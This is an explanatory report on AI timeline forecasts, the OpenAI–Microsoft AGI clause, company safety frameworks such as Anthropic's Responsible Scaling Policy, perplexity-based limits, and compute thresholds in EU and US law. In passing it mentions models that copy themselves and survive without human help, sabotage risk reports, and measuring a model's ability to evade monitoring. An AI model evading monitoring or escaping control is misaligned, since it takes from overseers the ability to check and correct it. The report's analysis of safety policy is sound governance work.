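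| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving that year | 5% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Total so far | 5% | 20% | 32% | 42% | 50% |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2030. A journalist who saw the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay, even though the forecast hadn't changed. Lifland and his co-authors were partly to blame for this kind of confusion, and they concede that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

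The articles also went out of date quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the forecasts kept moving earlier for the rest of the year. Someone who had read only the January coverage would have thought the forecasters were still moving away from 2027 when they were moving back toward it.

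A date caused a different kind of trouble for Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025, she argued that the EU needed a more flexible budget. According to the text published by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY), she said that 90% of the budget was committed from the start, based on plans from 2019 and 2020. She gave AI as an example of how much had changed since then. "We thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", she said, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

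Scientists asked what this was based on. After what they called a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. In an open letter, reprinted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), scientists dismissed these statements as marketing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter on 10 November with 73 signatures, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) reported more than 200.

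RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the signatories wanted von der Leyen to withdraw the remark and seek impartial scientific evidence. They had good reason to ask about her sources. The economist Owen Lamont, quoted in Daily Speculations, argued in 2002 that Wall Street forecasters may aim for profit, credibility or shock value rather than accuracy, and the heads of AI companies have similar incentives.

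The date helped in one way, since a remark that AI was advancing quickly would probably not have led anyone to demand the Commission's evidence. But the forecast still can't be graded, even though "next year" is now almost over, because "approach human reasoning" is too vague. Von der Leyen's defenders can cite the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in September 2026, and her critics can cite the ordinary office work that the best models still don't do to a professional standard. Her budget argument didn't need a date, because it rested on how hard it is to know what is coming.

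### The AGI clause

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is the best-known attempt to make a contract depend on an AI milestone. The companies changed it twice in six months, each time giving the milestone a smaller role:

| Version | When Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology end | Who decides whether AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | When OpenAI reaches AGI | OpenAI's board |
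| October 2025 | Models and products: 2032. Research methods: at AGI or in 2030, whichever is first | OpenAI declares it, then an independent panel of experts must confirm it |
| April 2026 | Models and products: 2032 | The question no longer matters |

The original clause had a serious flaw as a contract term, because OpenAI's own board would make the declaration and OpenAI stood to gain from it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is very open to argument. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. That test is easier to check, but a company could pass it by selling a very popular product that was far from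 AGI.

The expert panel in the October 2025 version dealt with the conflict of interest. But the companies did not publish the standard the panel would apply, and a great deal of money still depended on its decision. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, so every month of delay would have benefited Microsoft.

OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) announced the end of this dependence. The payments now run through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The October version already included the 2032 date for models and products, so the main change in April was the removal of the AGI clause, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* calls controversial. Without that clause, no one has to rule on AGI.

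This is an improvement for two companies that need to plan their investments. But the clause was also meant to keep any AGI that OpenAI built out of Microsoft's commercial control, and no fixed date can do that. The companies can enforce the new terms more easily because the terms leave out this harder goal. Microsoft's licence will run out in 2032 whether or not OpenAI has built AGI by then, so if OpenAI builds it in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for years afterwards.

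### Making either form checkable

Resolution criteria matter most, and they need to be written down before the result is known. *AI for AI 1* (2024), a market on the prediction site Manifold, is about when AI will be able to do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. Its author listed what such an AI must avoid, such as testing a model on the same data that trained it, and what it need not do, such as inventing new algorithms. The author also allowed one month for changes to the criteria. If OpenAI had published a list like this in October 2025, people would have had much less to argue about the following September.

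Even a simple date can need clarification. Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, originally had the deadline "by 2025", which could mean before 2025 began or before it ended. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, but Manifold had changed the title to "by the end of 2025" a year earlier and recorded the change on the page, so the ambiguity didn't cause a dispute.

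The same market resolves to yes if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, his opponent in the bet on Olympiad gold, acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. This rule isn't neutral, because Yudkowsky could in principle declare his own victory. It works reasonably well for a public contest with published scores, where a false claim would be embarrassing, but it would work badly for a company's internal research, which the other side can't see.

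A log of revisions makes it harder to change a forecast or a verdict quietly. AI Forecast Ledger shows a grading rule, links to evidence, and a dated history of verdicts for every prediction it tracks. Its entry on Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast, for example, shows that the site withdrew its first verdict after a day and issued a new one a week later.

That grade is unfair even with the log, because the site wrote its rule ten years after Hinton's forecast, and the rule is about radiologists' jobs while the forecast was about reading scans. Readers can see the mismatch only because the rule is public. It would have been better if Hinton had agreed to a rule in 2016, when nobody knew which rule would favour him.

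OpenAI still has time to do this for its automated researcher. It could say now which decisions people may still make for the system and how large a project the system must finish without help. It could let an outside group judge whether the system meets that definition, with access to internal data like METR had for eleven weeks at Anthropic. It could also publish any later change to the definition next to the original.

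## How do AI companies' safety policies use capability thresholds and dates?

AI companies tie their strictest safety measures to capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require a company to take new action. They use dates mainly to schedule testing and reporting. Anthropic's policy has the longest history, with nine versions since 2023. As its models came closer to the thresholds, Anthropic found it harder to tell whether a model had crossed one, and it now relies more on scheduled reports and dated public goals.

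### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take stated measures if a model reaches a stated capability. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through the example of an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. In this example, a model reaches the tripwire when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

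The "then" covers both the use and the storage of the model. The company may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A company that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

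Karnofsky thinks the commitment is an appealing compromise because it contains no date. People who expect the capability next year should welcome the commitment because the protections would come soon, while those who expect the capability in forty years, or never, can also accept it because it requires little more than running tests until then.

The two still have to agree on what the capability would lead to. Someone who thinks such a model would add little danger has no reason to accept expensive protections, whenever it arrives. The Active Site trial, in which novices did no better at laboratory work with language models than without them, offers some support for this view.

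Companies also need a way to recognise when a model can help novices make a biological weapon. The ideal experiment would compare novices trying to make a real weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody can run it. A version with a harmless pathogen is possible but slow and expensive. Another option is to have a human expert play a future AI over a chat service, which shows where novices most need help.

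Most tests just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them probably can't guide someone through making a weapon, but a good score doesn't show that a model has reached the capability threshold, because it might still be unable to do this.

People with different forecasts can agree on a commitment tied to a capability tripwire, but the company needs a good forecast to keep it, because protections take time to build. Suppose they take two years, and a company that expects the capability in four years plans to start building in two. If the capability arrives after one year, the company has to pause for two years or break its promise. Karnofsky expects companies to forecast when their models will reach the tripwire and to hire and plan accordingly. He also suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

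### Anthropic's first thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first such framework from any company. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on American biosafety levels. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, with biological weapons as the first concern. The safeguards for this level included strong measures against misuse, and security that criminals were unlikely to defeat and that even states could defeat only at significant expense. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models would be like.

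The policy also required Anthropic to run a full set of tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or the model had received three months' worth of improvements after its main training. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and argued that the delay had improved them. The next version, 2.0, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequency over quality.

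A delay of three days is trivial, and six months may well be a better interval. The review listed other shortfalls that matter more. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the policy's safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the tested model and a dangerous one. Outsiders can learn much less about safety from a missed date than from either of these faults, though the date is easier to describe.

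Combining a growth trigger with a time limit was sensible because a rough calculation shows that either can come first, depending on the speed of progress. Anthropic has used a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress were twice as fast, the yearly increase would be 81-fold and a fourfold increase would take less than four months, so the growth trigger would come first. A company testing only every six months could then see ninefold growth between tests, which would exceed a sixfold buffer.

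But the version that lengthened the interval also dropped the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic did not think the science of testing could support a precise figure. It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, since Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Staff would instead have to argue, from the best evidence available, that a model was far enough from each threshold. The change probably improved the assessments, but it left outsiders without a score they could compare with a fixed cutoff.

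Anthropic also relaxed its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Such a model would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, but would prompt further tests and faster preparation. This resembles the approach Sarma and colleagues recommend.

### Acting without a clear answer

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that any model had crossed the capability threshold for them. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

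Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are available by the time such studies finish, and faster AI progress makes their evidence even more out of date.

The decision is evidence that an if-then commitment can work. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it began using them while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. However, it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. An announcement that a model "might" have crossed a threshold is much less persuasive, and Anthropic admits that its uncertainty made its public case weak.

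The same month, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to it. That is plausible, but because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the month it took effect, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it did so because the requirement was too broad or because meeting it would have been inconvenient.

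Anthropic had more difficulty with its thresholds for AI research. It had had two since March 2025, and a model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

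Anthropic responded with a precaution, as it had with biology. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it now published the report for Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold from the policy.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now lists security strong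 enough to resist hackers working for a state only as a recommendation for the industry.

In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic added two measures that depend on dates. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its public models and some internal ones, assesses the overall risk and explains why Anthropic is going ahead. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. The goals in the spring of 2026 included these:

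- By July 2026, a set of policy proposals for governments
- By January 2027, an internal team that finds weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside testers do
- By July 2027, stronger security across the company

Anthropic chose these dates because it thought AI might automate research as early as the start of 2027, and it expected to have met most of the goals by then. If AI did automate research that early, the July 2027 security goal would come too late. Anthropic describes the goals as targets it will grade openly, not as hard commitments. It reported meeting two goals by April 2026, both among the easier ones: launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

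Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do research on the best models. Anthropic also cited ambiguous thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation. It thought a single company could not put in place some of the safeguards it would eventually need, and pointed to a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

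Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into expensive measures or a pause. They say this could have misled the public about the risk. A scheduled report avoids the problem because it is due whatever Anthropic concludes about its models.

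Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more positively, partly because the old commitment was weaker than it looked. Since October 2024, a clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also value the Risk Reports, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

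They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that calls the risk too high but defends the release would get far less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic makes no such promise for the case where a competitor is close behind and careless, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely case.

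### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on earlier versions of the policy when they decided whether to support Anthropic or work there. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent the company from backing out of its commitments later.

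Anthropic responds that the policy was always open to revision. Hubinger says he meant only that it stated its thresholds clearly, not that they would never change. This fits the text of the policy, but not the way Hubinger and others had used it to answer critics. People who ask whether a company would really pause can't learn that from a threshold the company can change.

Few people want Anthropic to follow the old rule for its own sake. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building stronger models, but he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. But both argue that Anthropic gained goodwill from the promise and should now lose some of that goodwill.

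The change damages the compromise that made if-then commitments attractive. People who expected dangerous AI soon could accept continued development because the company had promised to stop if it couldn't make the next step safe. If the company can withdraw the promise as the step approaches, these people have accepted continued development for little in return, while people who expected the capability in the distant future lose nothing. Karnofsky, who described the compromise in 2024, led the work on version 3.0.

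The new dates don't replace the promise, because Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything when a Risk Report comes out. Karnofsky sees this as an advantage because people can write more candidly when their conclusions won't block a product. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic can release a model whatever the report concludes. Both effects are real, and it is hard for one report to have both that candor and the power to stop a release.

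Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic releases a model about every two months, so three new models could appear between two reports. Anthropic therefore publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Outsiders can't see when Anthropic makes that determination.

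### Milestones that contain a clock

Version 3.0 replaced the two AI research thresholds with one, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is a milestone because a model could reach it in any year, but unlike a test score, it can't be recognised without measuring time. Someone has to choose a measure of progress, work out how fast it rose from 2018 to 2024, and track it for long enough to be sure that the pace has changed.

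Readers soon pointed out that the wording could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or only that researchers are twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the company meant the former. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of such progress in one year would increase effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9).

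Doubling productivity would have a much smaller effect. Suppose it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the threefold gain became ninefold, while computing power still grew threefold. The total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half years' normal progress in a year (ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5). Even this estimate is generous, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double discoveries. Under one reading, a company could therefore cross the threshold while AI progress was only 50% faster than normal.

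Anthropic has changed the definition again since then:

| In force from | A model crosses the AI research threshold if |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | it can automate an entry-level researcher's work (lower threshold), or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute (upper threshold) |
| February 2026 | it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help |
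| July 2026 | as in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) introduced the July change. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index, and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help but still improve by 10 with it. Under the April wording, the models may have crossed the threshold, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, but under the July wording they haven't, because progress is no faster than before.

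Anthropic argues that a steady pace of progress is no reason to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. That seems right, but in the example AI already accounts for half of all progress, and people may understand much less of the research than they did. Both would matter under a threshold based on human oversight.

In July, Anthropic also made the threshold harder to meet by counting faster progress only if further acceleration seems "likely". In April, it was enough that the trend "could" lead to further acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

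METR's central estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is 1.9, just short of the required 2. The margin of error extends well above 2, so the estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, as Cotra believes it has.

If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must send any heavily redacted Risk Report on that model to an outside reviewer. Its remaining promises to delay development also apply mainly to models at this level. The company may count a doubling of progress that it expects as well as one it has observed, so it could act before the evidence is complete. But it would then be relying on a forecast, and capability thresholds were supposed to make forecasts unnecessary.

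The threshold for new kinds of biological weapon also includes a date. A model crosses it by giving a well-funded team help that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Without this fixed baseline, each model would probably be compared with the one released a few months earlier. Each improvement might then look unimportant, and the industry could go from harmless models to very dangerous ones without any model crossing the threshold.

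### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. Some had promised to at the Seoul summit, and laws in California, New York and the EU now build on the same idea. The three original frameworks had different triggers, as Karnofsky described them in 2024:

| Company | Trigger | Consequence |
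|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model reaches a capability threshold | A specified set of stricter safeguards, or a pause |
| OpenAI | The model still scores "high" or "critical" in one of four risk categories after safeguards | No release at "high", no further development at "critical" |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a "critical capability level" | Safeguards chosen case by case, with a pause or extra precautions if they aren't ready |

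OpenAI scored the risk that remained after its safeguards, so it could still release a model with a dangerous ability if it judged that the safeguards worked. That makes sense, because users only have access to the model with its safeguards. But the decision depends on two judgments, how capable the model is and how well its safeguards work, and the final score doesn't show which judgment was doubtful.

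Google DeepMind had not yet decided which safeguards each level would require, but it intended to. Until it did, people with different expectations about AI could agree on the framework without agreeing on what Google would do. Google could also continue development by adding precautions, such as more precise early-warning tests, whereas the other two companies' rules pointed more directly to a pause.

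Both companies have revised their frameworks since 2024, and in 2026 they differ partly in what they test. Mowshowitz notes that hacking ability is a core test for OpenAI and Google but missing from version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. According to Williams and Freund, it had never been one of Anthropic's formal categories, only a capability under "active assessment".

The companies also report on different schedules. When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier company that regularly explained why it was going ahead despite the risks, which it does in its Risk Reports. The dispute over Google's Deep Think shows the weakness of tying reports to releases, because Google had to publish a new report only if the underlying model was new. A report due every six months leaves less room for argument about what counts as a new model, but a dangerous model might be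 in use for months before the report appears.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, based on perplexity, which every company already measures. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

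Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. For a passage of N fragments, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(fragment that actually came next)

and the perplexity is e^L. If a model gives every correct fragment a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

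Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. In Pachocki's version, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

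The proposal therefore sets milestones rather than dates for both stopping and resuming. A company would stop when a stated loss occurred and continue once its monitoring was good enough. If research on monitoring took ten years, the limit would last ten years. Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment under competitive pressure before it ever had to use it, and a limit without an end date would face the same pressure. A shared limit should be easier to keep than one company's promise, but only if the other companies keep it too.

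Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply on 4 December together with Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This would be useful in a threshold, since a company could tell that a model was going to reach a limit before the model was finished. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone from METR who thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

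Kaplan's most serious objection is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining, including what it gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
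| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it doesn't restrict and which may be more dangerous. A threshold that changes behaviour in this way could do more harm than having no threshold.

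These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan's similar alternative would combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has redefined the last of these twice since February, so the combination would bring back some of the ambiguity that a single number is meant to avoid.

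A common limit would also be hard to set in practice because each company measures loss on its own code. oaoage notes that outsiders can therefore compare how fast the companies' figures are falling, but not the figures themselves. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic could both have a loss of 0.88 yet differ considerably in quality. Before setting a common limit, the companies would have to agree on a shared set of text and keep it out of all their training data.

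## How do AI laws decide which systems are covered and when rules change?

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York base their strictest rules on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute means the same thing at every company, unlike the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, and the ability achieved with a given amount of compute changes every year.

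### Three laws, two numbers

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law that includes the July 2026 amendments, these models must have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

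Companies with such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting access to a model or fining its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and developers can't exempt a model above it by arguing that it is harmless. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

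Both states also have a revenue test. In California, any company that has trained or started to train a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most duties apply only if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, smaller companies must publish a high-level report on each model, and larger ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

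| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, open to challenge | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million |

The revenue test spares small companies duties they might struggle to meet, but a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its model is. New York's original bill instead covered models that had cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have met that test but would now escape the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch to revenue as one of the changes that brought the law closer to California's.

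The revenue test also adds a delay. If a company's revenue went from nothing to $2 billion during 2027, it would not take on the heavier duties until 2028.

### Why legislators chose compute

A company can calculate training compute before it starts training. For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments. That gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's line and below the American one. An outsider can make a rough check from the number of chips a company used and how long they ran.

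No test of a dangerous ability gives as clear an answer as a compute threshold. If a legal duty depended on tests as inconclusive as the ones Anthropic ran on biology, companies and regulators would start by arguing about whether it applied. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the usual argument for using compute, that it correlates with capability and risk and is easier to quantify than the other inputs to a model. The paper describes compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

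California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it weighs a new definition of a frontier model, to consider whether developers could apply the definition before training begins and whether outsiders could verify the result.

Compute is a poor guide to ability in some cases, however. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that weaken the connection:

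- more efficient training methods
- distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one
- reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute

A developer can use any of these to build a strong model that falls below the threshold. In principle, the European Commission can designate such a model anyway, but California and New York would have to change their laws to cover it.

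### How a fixed number drifts

Over time, a fixed threshold becomes too high for one purpose and too low for another. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate normal progress. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP to produce in 2023 would then take 10^25 / 27, or about 4 × 10^23, in 2026. If that ability was dangerous enough to regulate in 2023, the threshold should have fallen. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, so ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, and a law meant to cover only the most advanced models needs a higher threshold.

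Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and gives algorithmic improvements and better hardware as examples of reasons. Better algorithms are mainly an argument for lowering the threshold and better hardware for raising it, but the Act doesn't settle which matters more.

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, assumed that the chapter's rules would bind only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the threshold may soon cover many models besides the most advanced ones.

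Kumar and Manning tried to estimate how many more. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. These are the median numbers of models above each line:

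| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| More than 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| More than 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 3 | 0 to 8 |

Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 FLOP to the American 10^26 would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, about as many as will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026.

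Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because they fitted it to data from those years. Its estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 is better evidence, since Epoch AI counted 24. The inputs are still rough. The growth rate of 4.1 is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and Kumar and Manning call the weights subjective.

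The totals also differ from the number of models the laws cover. Some developers won't offer their models in Europe, and some large models generate only images or video, which may not count as general-purpose. But the totals may miss some covered models, because the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, and companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have duties too.

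### Thresholds that follow the largest model

Legislators could instead cover every model within a certain distance of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning estimate how many new models a year would fall within a factor of ten. Their totals for fixed thresholds build up over time, so a fair comparison needs the yearly increases in those totals:

| New models each year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
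|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

A regulator with a fixed number of staff would prefer the last row. That row also fits the AI Act's purpose better, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and uses a fixed threshold only for the presumption that a model has them.

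A moving threshold removes much of the advantage of using compute, because a company could no longer work out in advance whether the law would cover its model. That would depend on what its competitors were training in secret. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, which would help with short training runs but not long ones.

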